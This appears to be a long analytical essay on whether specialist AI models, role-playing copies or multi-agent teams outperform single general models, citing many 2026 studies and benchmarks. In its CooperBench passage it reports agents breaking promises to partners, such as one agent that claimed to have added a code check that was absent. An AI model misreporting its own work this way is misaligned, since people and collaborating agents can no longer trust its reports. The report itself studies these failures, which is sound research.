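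Protein design used to look similar, since specialized biology models did most of it. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests showed evidence that some of these proteins bound to each of five targets. The overall success rate was 11%, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. We would need their success rate on the same targets to tell which kind of model designs better proteins.

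Models from the GPT-6 family have now designed proteins and controlled robots, which is close to the combination that Goldfeder and colleagues advised against. The general model ranked above the specialist models it was compared with in robotics, but it still used specialist models in protein design, where it did most of the design work itself.

### What keeps a specialist ahead

Specialist models have an advantage when model size is limited. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a legal model with 1.7 billion parameters that performs about as well as a general model with 8 billion, and *Reasoning4Sciences* finds that legal models can often match general ones four to five times their size. A smaller model is useful when it has to run on a hospital's own computers, or when the price of each answer is important. A user who can afford the largest general model has less reason to choose the specialist.

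Specialist models can outperform general ones at narrow tasks with exact conventions. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), general models were less accurate than task-specific ones at matching medical terms to entries in standard catalogs, and gave many false answers. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports an average score of 0.68 for a model trained on labor law, compared with 0.61 for the strongest general models. The specialist model was better at predicting which legal provision applied to a set of facts, but worse at identifying the parties' claims.

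That advantage may not extend to related tasks. In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on open-ended legal questions in Chinese. The 8-billion-parameter version of LegalOne scored 65.1 percent, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 56.4 but behind the best general model at 75.2. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tested how well models judge other models' legal answers. It found no clear advantage for LegalOne, and general models beat most of the models trained specifically for judging.

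A specialist model can also lose its lead as newer base models improve. The four older or less closely matched legal models in Chen and colleagues' test all scored under 20 percent, and two of them came from developers who worked mainly with non-Chinese law. In Hu and colleagues' test, an earlier legal model scored 44.8, while the newer Qwen3-8B scored 64.1 before any legal training. GPT-4, a general model, similarly overtook BloombergGPT, a finance model announced in 2023, on several financial tests. An owner can restore the lead by repeating the fine-tuning on a better base model, as long as the data are still useful.

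Specialist models keep their advantage longest when they are trained on data that the general model's developer cannot get, such as a hospital's scans or a bank's loan files. These data may be private, or too expensive for anyone outside the field to collect and label. If the developer obtains them, it can train the next general model on them, and every copy of that model will then have the specialist's skill.

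## Can copies of one model divide labor through roles alone?

A company that wants a customs specialist and a payroll specialist can create both from one model by giving two instances different instructions, tools and notes. This requires no training and costs almost nothing. But an instance that can play either role can usually play both, so separate roles are only worthwhile if the group does better than a single instance with all the tools.

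One result in Gu and Lin's programming tests was encouraging. GPT-6.1-Sol solved slightly more tasks, at a lower cost, when it delegated routine work to other instances of itself. Gu and Lin wrote those roles themselves. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) instead use a market to select which roles survive among agents that all run on the same frozen weights.

### A market where every trader has the same weights

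Each agent in this market consists of two prompts, a bid and some money. The first prompt describes when the agent should wake up, and the second describes what it should do. At every step, the model reads the work so far and decides for each agent in turn whether its wake-up condition applies. The highest bidder among those that wake up takes the next action. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the house if it is first. The last agent to act collects the reward if the task succeeds.

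Suppose three agents start with 10 units each and work on a math problem with a reward of 6.

| Event | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planner wins with a bid of 2 and pays the house | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Executor wins with a bid of 3 and pays the planner | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Verifier wins with a bid of 4 and pays the executor | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| The answer is right, and the verifier collects 6 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

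All three make a profit, though only the verifier receives the reward directly. If the answer is wrong, the verifier ends with 6 instead of 12, and after three wrong answers in a row it is at −2 and bankrupt. The loss then moves back to the executor, without a central planner having to work out which agent caused the failure. If no other agent wakes up at the checking stage, the replacement verifier enters with a bid just above zero, say 0.1. The executor now pays 3 for its turn and gets back 0.1, so it will soon go bankrupt too unless its work improves.

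The payment rule comes from John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s, which Eric Baum later used in a program he called the Hayek machine. Baum's agents followed simple fixed rules, and Qi and colleagues replaced these with prompts.

Agents also pay rent from time to time, so one that never acts eventually goes bankrupt. The system creates new agents by mutating the prompts of the richest agent, or by amending the prompts of a poor or bankrupt one to correct what went wrong. The first time a new agent wakes up, its bid is set slightly above the highest rival bid, which guarantees it at least one turn. Its bid never changes after that. For the final test, Qi and colleagues freeze the population, so there are no further payments, new agents or bankruptcies.

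### Did the market beat one agent with every tool?

Qi and colleagues tested the market on five kinds of task. They restricted its agents, for example by giving each one a single tool or a short output limit, and compared them with unrestricted "complete" agents.

| Task | Market, main result | Market, mean | Complete agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems, Llama-3.1-8B (% correct) | 57.0 | 43.9 | 51.9 |
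| Math problems, Gemma-2-9B (% correct) | 45.1 | not given | 44.3 |
| Financial research (% correct) | 60.0 | 52.5 | 45.0, or 50.0 with learning |
| Scientific research (% correct) | 20.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 at best, mean 1.8, with learning |
| Running a neural network on a chip (energy × time, lower is better) | 39.3 | not given | 43.1 |
| Moving data between clouds (cost in dollars, lower is better) | 657 | 673 | 930, with learning |

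The paper most emphasizes the result in the first row, where the math agents rose from 15.9 percent to 57.0, above the complete agent's 51.9. However, the paper's table of variations gives 57.0 as the best result and 43.9 as the mean, 8 points below the complete agent. The paper doesn't specify whether the mean is over separate training runs or over stages of one run. Either way, it compares the best of several results with a single figure that somebody else published for the base model.

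The starting point of 15.9 percent is also misleadingly low, because the agents could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time, which is often too few to solve a competition problem. Much of the rise therefore recovers ability that the model had before the researchers restricted it. Unlike the complete agent, the market also practiced on 100 problems.

In finance, the market's score on a 20-question test rose from 45 to 60 percent after 30 training tasks, or from 9 correct answers to 12. Its mean of 52.5 percent is 10.5 correct answers, compared with 9 for the ordinary complete agent and 10 for complete agents that could also learn from shared experience. An average lead of half a question over the best alternative is very weak evidence that roles help.

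The market's clearest lead is on the cloud task. Its three attempts cost $673 on average, compared with $930 for OpenEvolve, a single programming agent that improves its code by evolution. The market used 30 episodes to OpenEvolve's 300 rounds, but this comparison understates how much work the market did. The ten episodes that the paper lists averaged about 11 actions each. At that rate, 30 episodes would take over 300 actions, and every agent had to make a wake-up decision before each action. On the chip task, the market's lead over a complete agent using the same model was about 9 percent.

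Qi and colleagues also tested the market with parts removed. Without the auction, the mean finance score fell from 52.5 to 48.0, a difference of about one question. It fell to 26.0 when they stopped creating agents by amending failed ones, and to 33.5 when they stopped mutating successful ones. Most of the benefit in finance therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts based on experience. A developer could do the same for a single generalist, and the finance test included a version of this in the complete agents that learned from experience.

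### Why didn't the generalist take over?

Qi and colleagues tested in finance whether an agent with every tool would win most of the auctions and drive out the specialists. They added an agent with all four tools to the usual population. Its family grew briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank to one agent and stayed there. Meanwhile, the agents that searched official company filings and those that searched the web each multiplied to between five and eight.

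Qi and colleagues explain this by suggesting that experience makes a broad prompt more cautious but a narrow one more precise. The generalist's first prompt mostly listed the correct format for each tool. Later versions added sensible but wide-ranging advice to break the question into parts, cover every year, prefer company-wide totals, use consistent accounting definitions, compare sources and check that the answer was plausible. The filings agent received corrections for a few mistakes that it made repeatedly, such as using the wrong fiscal year or taking one division's figure for the whole company's.

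That may well be right, but the market's rules make the result hard to interpret. Bids never change and newcomers enter above their rivals, so a new agent takes an older one's work without having to be better at it. Suppose the generalist bids 5 and handles filing searches well. A new filings agent enters at 5.1 and wins every such search from then on, even if it is slightly worse, as long as it earns enough to stay solvent. The generalist can't raise its bid, so its income falls while it still has to pay rent.

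Qi and colleagues prove that agents that overbid eventually go bankrupt, and that the highest surviving bid in a situation settles close to what the best possible agent is worth. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring with stable rewards and that nearly optimal new agents keep arriving. A run of 30 training tasks may be much too short for these results to appear, since a mediocre specialist can stay solvent for a while on its starting money.

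The number of agents is also a poor measure of market power, because a single generalist could win half of all auctions and still count as one agent. Qi and colleagues write that specialists frequently won, but they don't report what share of auctions specialists and generalists each won. Having many descendants isn't always a sign of success either, since the system sometimes creates a new agent by amending the poorest one. The strongest evidence for the specialists' market power is that the system also copies the richest agent, so a generalist that earned most of the market's income should have had more descendants.

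Their own scientific research run partly contradicts the explanation. Early on, one successful attempt took ten steps and used all five roles, with the verifier checking the executor's work three times. By the 33rd episode, a task on purifying proteins took only three steps (plan, execute, answer) and received full marks. Literature and verifier agents were still in the population, but neither took part. The executor's prompt had grown from four instructions to eight, which now included counting its equations, testing special cases and substituting the result back into the original problem. Descendants of this executor were responsible for nine of the eleven successful episodes.

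So one agent did better with a broader prompt that covered much of another role's work. The additions probably helped because they all served one activity, deriving an answer, whereas the finance generalist had to manage four different tools. The verifier was still used at least once more, in a later episode of the same run on a nerve receptor, which again took ten steps and all five roles. Changes to prompts can apparently undo a division of labor that prompts created, when one agent learns to do another's job.

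### Why copies tend to do the same thing

Qi and colleagues' agents started with different prompts. Copies that start with the same prompt tend to make the same choice, which is a more basic problem. Suppose three instances enter a maze with three doors, and each has an 80 percent chance of trying the first door and a 10 percent chance of trying each of the others. All three instances would take the same door 51 percent of the time and would cover all three doors only 5 percent of the time. To divide the search, they need some small difference between them or a message.

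Near-identical animals can solve this problem without a leader. Clonal raider ants reproduce without mating, so the workers in a colony can be almost the same genetically. Ulrich and colleagues (2018) put such workers, all of the same age, into colonies of up to 16 and tracked their movements. In larger colonies, the workers differed more consistently in what they did, with some spending more time away from the nest than others, and the colonies also grew better. A simple model can explain how the work gets divided. If one ant responds to hungry larvae slightly sooner than the rest, it feeds them before the others react, which leaves the others free to do something else. The experiment shows that workers don't need different genes to settle into different tasks, but because it varied colony size, it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the better growth.

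In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of a language model could learn to organize themselves. They trained teams of four instances of a small Qwen3 model, with no leader and no assigned roles. Each instance worked privately but could send messages to the others. The team received a reward of 1 if any member succeeded, reduced by up to a quarter depending on how much of its token budget the team had used. A team that succeeded with half its budget would receive 0.875.

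Eight teams attempted each problem, and the training compared their rewards. If four teams earned 0.875 and four earned nothing, training made every token the successful teams wrote, including their messages, more likely and every token the others wrote less likely. All the instances shared the resulting weights. Jha and colleagues gave the instances random names in every attempt, so none could become the permanent leader or the regular explorer of the second door.

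In one task, the instances had to find the exit of a maze in which each junction had three doors leading further in. Teams of four trained with messages found the exit 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.3 percent for teams trained without them. For four instances trained to work alone, the chance that at least one would find it was 80.2 percent. The teams without messages did much worse when the exit was behind the third door, because their members tended to start with the first. Teams with messages did about equally well wherever the exit was, because members claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished.

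But these copies developed that system from examples. Before the main training, Jha and colleagues had the model imitate scripted explorers that announced which branch they were taking and reported dead ends. Imitation alone brought the teams to 84.9 percent, and training with the reward then added 4.7 points. Teams that skipped the imitation stage reached only 13.5 percent, slightly below the 15.1 percent for solo instances trained the same way. With 12 or more instances, messages no longer gave an advantage, because that many independent searchers nearly always found the exit anyway. Each version had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

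The other task needed no scripted examples. Each of four instances received one secret number, and the team had to produce the full list in order. Training raised the success rate from 1.6 to 93.2 percent, and most teams settled on the simplest method, where each instance announces its number once to the whole team. Teams using this method coordinate very well but don't specialize, because all four instances do the same thing.

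Jha and colleagues then rewarded each instance only for its own correct list. The success rate was just 12.5 percent, and many instances stopped sending their numbers at all, because announcing a number helps only the others. The instances all had the same weights, so this result suggests that identical weights aren't enough to prevent the conflicts of interest between employer and employee that Patel expected a firm run by copies of one mind to escape. The copies also need a shared goal, which here depended on how the developer assigned the rewards.

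### Roles among thousands of copies

OpenAI has taken minimal organization much further. In September 2026, it announced that a system of 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Noam Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, discussed it in an interview with Patel, *Noam Brown* (2026). He sees a group of agents mainly as a way to do more thinking at once when a single agent would take too long. He considers this less efficient than one long train of thought because no single agent has all the context.

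According to 林 (2026), *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说*, a Chinese version of the interview, OpenAI gives the agents little more than the ability to send messages directly into one another's context. A hierarchy develops, including something like middle managers. Brown says nobody designed this particular arrangement, but that OpenAI supplies some initial guidance on how to communicate and the model has learned about human organizations from its training text. OpenAI also deliberately trains the agents to cooperate. As with the maze explorers, earlier examples shaped much of the division of labor.

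Brown gives the multi-agent system less than 10 percent of the credit for Navier–Stokes and attributes most of the rest to the strength of the underlying model. But OpenAI hadn't tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the hierarchy contributed.

Smaller experiments do compare teams with independent copies. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents a shared directory for their findings but no predefined roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many tasks as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately. In another test, agents had to make a program for recognizing handwritten digits as small as possible while keeping it accurate. Four communicating instances of GPT-5.6 Sol got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four working alone reached 3,160.

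Much of this benefit may come from sharing discoveries, which makes the instances' contexts more alike, rather than from dividing the work. If one instance finds a trick that saves 500 bytes, the other three can build on it immediately. Park and colleagues also found that independent agents could do better when compute was limited or there was no clear measure of progress.

Current models seem to handle some kinds of role better than others. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result, but do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no obvious hierarchy. For example, an instance that checks a customs form and returns a list of errors is acting as a tool, while a permanent customs department that has to negotiate with payroll is closer to a peer.

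### What roles leave distinct

Copies of one model can take different roles with identical weights, even after being trained to work together. Jha and colleagues, for example, used the experience of all four instances to update one set of weights. Each copy learned how to claim any of the doors, and the context determined which door it claimed.

After training, the agents in Qi and colleagues' market differ only in their prompts, tool permissions, bids and bank balances, which would all fit in a short file. The executor's skill isn't tied to one running copy, so if its eight instructions work very well, a developer can quickly paste them into every instance.

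Some of these differences are still worth keeping. A company may want only one instance to have permission to make payments, even though any of them could, for the same reason that it doesn't give every employee the key to the safe. The notes from a long role may also be too long for every instance to read. But the company could reassign the permission or the notes to another instance whenever it liked.

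Roles also can't supply a skill that the shared model lacks. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the prompts may limit what their agents can learn when a task requires new abilities. A developer can prompt an instance to check the fiscal year, but probably can't teach it to read X-rays that way. That requires training the weights, and if the developer trains each role separately on its own records, the copies will no longer be identical.

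## When do coordination costs cancel the gains from specialization?

If a payroll specialist can't read customs forms, it has to rely on another agent's account of them, and somebody has to check that their work fits together. Coordination costs are whatever a group spends or loses in dividing work, passing it on, checking it and combining the results. A single generalist avoids them. Researchers have measured some of these costs in groups of AI agents, though the agents were often identical copies.

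### How work gets lost between agents

In *CooperBench* (January 2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues gave pairs of programming agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. The two agents in a pair each had to add a different feature to the same program. In one task, both features changed the way the program saves images. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and couldn't see each other's changes, but they could send messages at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they had one agent build both features alone.

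With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half as often as one agent. Each agent could take up to 100 actions and a higher limit didn't help, so a shortage of effort doesn't explain the gap. Neither does different training, since both members of a pair ran on the same model. The pairs miscommunicated a great deal, whereas Patel expected copies of one mind to have almost no miscommunication. However, he had in mind copies exchanging the numbers inside the network, and these agents exchanged ordinary text.

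Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and identified why each one failed. In 42 percent of them, one agent clearly announced what it was doing, but the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the merged program contained no such check. In the other 26 percent, the agents failed to communicate, for example when one didn't answer a direct question.

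Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They made conflicting edits less common, especially when an agent sent a plan in its first turn. The conflict rate was 29.4 percent with such a plan and 51.5 percent without one. But pairs that could send messages didn't succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. In one failure, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Like the Kodak designers in Dessein and Santos's example, they produced parts that didn't fit together.

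In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, success would have fallen somewhat even if coordination had not become harder. Two features that each work 83 percent of the time will both work 69 percent of the time, while three will all work 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent. The measured rates for three and four agents are well below that, so coordination probably got harder too.

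Mistakes can also spread. Suppose a customs agent misreads a shipment's weight as 900 kilograms instead of 90. Two other agents never see the form, so one books a truck that is much too large and the other bills the client for it. If each of ten handoffs goes right 95 percent of the time, the whole chain goes right only 60 percent of the time. Catching half of the errors at each step raises this to 78 percent, but adds ten checks to the work.

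In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted failures like these into three types: poor task specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. According to Imas and colleagues, the systems in that study failed on 41 to 87 percent of their tasks. A single agent might have failed on many of the same tasks, so that range doesn't measure coordination costs.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, also examines how errors spread. Imas and colleagues report its finding that groups without coordination amplified early errors up to 17.2 times. But in Kim and colleagues' statistical model, neither error amplification nor the number of agents had a clear effect by itself, so the figure doesn't translate directly into lost performance.

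Groups can fail even when every member is competent and honest. Suppose four agents have to choose between two ports. All four know several minor advantages of the first port, but only one knows that its crane is broken. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic with this structure. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Groups of one newer model, Mythos 5, were right about 85 percent of the time. Much of the groups' disadvantage in such cases may therefore come from weaknesses that better models will not have. CooperBench's results may soon be out of date for the same reason, since it tested models from 2025.

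### Do teams do better, or just spend more?

A team usually processes more tokens than a single agent, and extra tokens often improve answers by themselves. To find out whether dividing the work helps, researchers have to give the single agent the same number of tokens as the team.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this at Stanford, and they also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team writes from C. A result called the data processing inequality then gives

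I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple. Anybody who has C could write the same messages and then answer from them exactly as the team does, so the best possible answer from C is at least as good as the best possible answer from M.

The inequality accounts for the information available to a model but not for the work of using it. A very large number determines its prime factors, but a model that receives the factors in a message is much better off than one that has to find them. Real models also overlook details in long texts. Tran and Kiela allow for this and predict that teams will catch up with a single agent as that agent gets worse at using its context.

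One study tested four models on questions that require several facts in sequence, using five team designs. In one, workers solved the steps in order and passed on their results. In another, four workers took the roles of solver, fact finder, skeptic and second solver. In the other three, workers handled parts of the question in parallel, debated, or answered independently and had a judge pick the best answer. Every design had the same total budget of thinking tokens, so a budget of 500 gave each of the four roles 125.

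| Average score (percent correct) | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Steps in sequence | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| Four roles | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Parallel parts | 32.2 | 34.2 |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens, which they consider too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, they found that the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. But the differences at 500 tokens are small, and some teams did better in particular cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, debate scored 66.0 percent on one set of questions, and the single agent scored 60.0 percent. Part of that gap may be a measurement artifact, because a single call to Gemini tended to produce less visible thinking than requested, and teams made several calls.

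The study's budget covers thinking tokens but leaves out prompts, which favors the teams because they have to process prompts many times. But the questions are short and each step depends on the one before, so there was little to gain from dividing them.

Kim and colleagues also matched the reasoning-token budgets of single agents and teams, at an average of about 4,800 tokens per attempt. Imas and colleagues report that teams in that study did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on planning tasks whose steps had to happen in order. This may be because teams spread their tokens over more turns. A hybrid design, in which workers answer to a coordinator and also message one another, took 44.3 turns on average, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. If both used the average budget, the single agent had about 670 tokens for each turn and the hybrid team about 110. The number of turns also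 grew faster than the team, roughly tripling whenever the number of agents doubled.

Teams gained in some of Kim and colleagues' tests. According to Tran and Kiela, these gains came mainly with weaker models or harder tasks, and shrank or reversed as the underlying model improved.

### A swarm that won at equal cost

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more favorable result for teams in *SwarmBench*. They had an orchestrator create helpers, choose a model for each and combine their work. For comparison, they let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising its answer until it had spent as much as a Haiku 4.5 orchestrator and its helpers spent on average per task.

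The swarm still won on three of the four tasks. When the task was to write a long survey from several papers, one Haiku agent scored 26.2, one with a budget matching the swarm's scored 31.3, and the swarm scored 40.5. Spending therefore accounts for about a third of the swarm's lead over the first agent. The swarm also beat the agent with the matched budget at answering questions about many documents and at collecting facts from the web. It lost at finding the causes of software failures, but its score there was only 2 out of 100, too low to draw much of a conclusion from.

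Some of the remaining two thirds of the swarm's lead on surveys may come from access to a model that writes better surveys, rather than from dividing the work. The single agent could use only Haiku, while the swarm could give work to any of six models. One of them, GPT-5-mini, scored 33.4 on the surveys when working alone, more than Haiku did with the larger budget. A fairer test of division would limit the swarm to copies of Haiku, or let the single agent pick the best of the six models for each task.

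### Paying for speed

A team of agents can use more tokens than a single agent and still be worth using if it finishes sooner. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) quotes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time.

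Ord expects n agents to be worth n^λ times as much computation as one agent, where λ is lower the more they get in one another's way. If λ is 1, n agents are worth n times as much as one, and if λ is 0, extra agents add nothing. He estimates that ten times as many agents are worth 3 to 5 times as much, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. To do the same work as a single agent, a group needs n^(1−λ) times as many tokens in total but could finish in 1/n^λ of the time.

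| Agents | Total tokens, λ = 0.5 | Time, λ = 0.5 | Total tokens, λ = 0.7 | Time, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 38% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 2.3 | 14% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 4 | 4% |

The lower value of λ matches the result for four agents. At that value, sixteen agents need twice as many tokens as four. The row for 100 agents is an extrapolation, and a task with many steps that must happen in order would not speed up nearly that much.

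These figures may understate the value of groups for very long tasks. When a single agent's thinking outgrows its context window, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent has to compress its notes and may lose information each time. Ord suggests in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that a single agent would gain less from thinking beyond that point.

Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* also claims that a system with up to 300 helpers cuts the time for large searches by a factor of up to 4.5. This is the company's own figure, and a customer would also need to know the difference in cost.

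In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) distinguishes how much a system achieves from how well it "grasps" a task. A system has a better grasp if it reaches the same result with less work and no extra information. A group may achieve more than any of its members and still have a poorer grasp than a single system with all their resources, because some of the group's work goes into organizing itself. A firm facing a deadline might accept that extra work, but a firm that processes forms overnight would usually be better off with half the speed at half the cost.

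### How good must a specialist be to repay twice the tokens?

Suppose a generalist completes 40 percent of a firm's jobs and costs $1 per attempt, or $2.50 per completed job. A team of specialists uses twice as many tokens at the same price per token, so it costs $2 per attempt. To match the generalist's $2.50, the team has to complete 80 percent of the jobs. If the generalist completed more than half of the jobs, even a team that completed every job would cost more per completed job.

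The team has a much easier target if completed jobs are valuable. If each is worth $20, the extra dollar per attempt pays for itself once the team completes 5 more jobs in every hundred. But the firm could also spend that dollar on letting the generalist think longer. If that would raise the generalist's completion rate from 40 percent to 46 percent, the team would have to complete more than 46 percent of its jobs to be the better use of the money.

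Specialists might instead save tokens by working more efficiently. Let a generalist use 1 unit of tokens for a job. Specialists who are s times as efficient use 1/s for the same work, plus h for messages, checks and repeated reading. They break even when

1/s + h = 1, or s = 1/(1 − h)

If coordination uses 20 percent of the tokens a generalist would need for the whole job, specialists have to be 1.25 times as efficient to break even. At 50 percent they have to be twice as efficient, and at 80 percent, five times. At 100 percent, no amount of skill at the job can make up for the overhead, so the team would have to reduce it, for example by sending fewer messages.

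A lower price per token is a more dependable advantage because it applies to the overhead too. If every member of the team runs on a model that costs a third as much per token and does the job equally well, the firm can use twice as many tokens and still pay a third less.

### Do different models coordinate worse than copies?

Copies of the same model have some practical advantages, such as reusing one another's saved results for text they have already processed. CooperBench shows that these advantages don't guarantee good teamwork. It can't show whether two different models would have done worse unless researchers compare such pairs with pairs of copies on the same tasks.

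A mixed team's main potential advantage is that its members make different mistakes. Suppose three agents vote on an answer and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80 percent of the time. Imas and colleagues cite research by Hong and Page in which diverse groups of problem solvers beat groups of the most able individuals, who shared blind spots.

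Real copies fall between these extremes, because they don't always answer alike. Suppose three copies give the same answer to half of the questions and err independently on the other half, and each is right 80 percent of the time on both halves. Their majority vote is right 84.8 percent of the time. Replacing two of the copies with different models whose errors are fully independent helps only if each new model is right at least 73 percent of the time. If each is right 70 percent of the time, the mixed team is right only 82.6 percent of the time, because the added variety doesn't make up for the weaker models.

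In a rough comparison of this kind, Gao and colleagues found that on three of four tasks, voting among the six models scored higher than picking the best of several answers from GPT-5-mini.

| Task | One GPT-5-mini answer | Best of several GPT-5-mini answers | Vote among six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about many documents | 18.2 | 20.7 | 34.9 |
| Causes of software failures | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
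| Long surveys | 33.4 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| Collecting facts from the web | 6.3 | 17.7 | 26.7 |

The large gains on documents and web searches suggest that different models contributed useful answers. But Gao and colleagues didn't match the two methods' costs in this comparison, and the methods also choose the final answer differently. Either factor could explain some of the lead.

Another of their results supports mixed teams more directly. They gave a GPT-5.4 orchestrator notes on how well each helper model had done in earlier work, along with two kinds of general advice on running the team. Removing the notes lowered scores by an average of 2.5 points, more than removing either kind of advice. Knowing which model to use evidently helped, which it could not have done if all the helpers were the same.

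Combining answers can also lose the benefit of variety. In an earlier exercise, Azhar and Warren found that a blend of several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model. If only one of six models notices something important, a vote or a blended summary will tend to drop it.

Gu and Lin's programming tests also gave mixed results: the team of identical copies solved more tasks, but the team with a smaller helper cost less per task. The helper was also a weaker generalist rather than a specialist. None of these experiments can settle whether specialists coordinate worse, because none replaces copies with fine-tuned specialists in the same team, on the same budget, and measures both the number of failures between agents and the quality of each agent's own work.

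### Which tasks are worth dividing?

The order of the steps in a task limits how much a group can do at once. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, where an agent can start a step only when all the steps it depends on are complete. Four agents can finish 12 independent one-hour steps in 3 hours. But if each step depends on the one before, four agents need 12 hours, the same as one agent would, and three of them are idle at any given time.

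Steps that can be done separately may still have to produce a consistent result. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks was to download about 11 files from simulated websites that also contained drafts, duplicates and outdated versions. The files could be downloaded separately, but the final folder had to hold exactly the right set. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 40.1 on this task when working alone and 34.3 when orchestrating a swarm. Across the benchmark, orchestrators were generally worse at combining their helpers' results than at dividing up the task or assigning the parts.

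The case for dividing work is stronger when inputs are long. The multi-document questions averaged more than 200,000 tokens of text, spread over more than 24 documents. On these questions, Haiku scored 16.1 alone and 40.4 with a swarm. Each helper could read a few documents closely and report only the relevant parts, so the orchestrator had much less to read. This fits Tran and Kiela's prediction that teams become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of everything in its context. Long inputs could also favor specialists, but copies of one model can divide the documents just as well.

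Checking that is reliable and takes little work stops errors before they spread, and it lets a group benefit from a good idea that only one member has. If three independent agents are each right 80 percent of the time, at least one of them will be right 99.2 percent of the time. A majority vote would give the right answer 89.6 percent of the time, but a reliable check can pick out the right answer whenever there is one.

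In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such a check in physics. They asked groups of up to 48 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to design materials in which an unusual state of electrons would be more robust. A larger energy gap makes the state harder to disturb, and a standard numerical calculation can estimate the gap for any proposed design. The agents had no assigned roles and shared their results on a message board.

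Starting from two known designs, the best groups increased the gap by factors of 10.8 and 16.3. Six agents working separately increased it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2 on the first design. On the second, three of the six found nothing that passed the tests, and the others reached 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5. Each agent in a group used fewer tokens than an agent working alone, but the groups had many more members, so their total token use may well have been higher.

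In the first two hours, one group of 18 copies used 38 distinct search strategies, while two separate agents used 6 between them. One member of the group found an improvement of 1.3 times, and a second raised it to 2.4 times. A third combined ideas from six agents to reach 2.9 times, then more than 10 times with the same approach. The copies had identical weights, but their different starting attempts and shared record of what had worked produced much of the variety that people might seek from a team of specialists.

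## Can specialists be merged back into one model?

A developer that trains a customs specialist and a payroll specialist from the same base doesn't have to keep both. If it can combine them easily and with little loss of skill, specialization is only a stage in training a single model, and every instance ends up with both skills. If combining them loses a lot of skill, the developer has a reason to keep them separate, and the two will probably drift further apart as training continues. Joining them with a router, as FlexOlmo does, keeps each specialist as a distinct part of a larger model, while the goal of merging is one model of the original size.

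### Adding up the changes

The fastest way to merge works directly on the weights:

merged weights = base + c₁ × (specialist 1's changes) + c₂ × (specialist 2's changes) + …

In a plain average of two specialists, each coefficient c is 1/2. Suppose that training on customs raises one weight by 0.4 and training on payroll lowers the same weight by 0.2. In the merged model, that weight rises by 0.1, which is only a quarter of the increase from customs training and is in the wrong direction for payroll.

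Averaging specialists' weights weakens their skills even when the specialists don't conflict. If customs training raises a weight by 0.4 and no other specialist changes it, averaging two specialists leaves an increase of 0.2, and averaging ten leaves 0.04.

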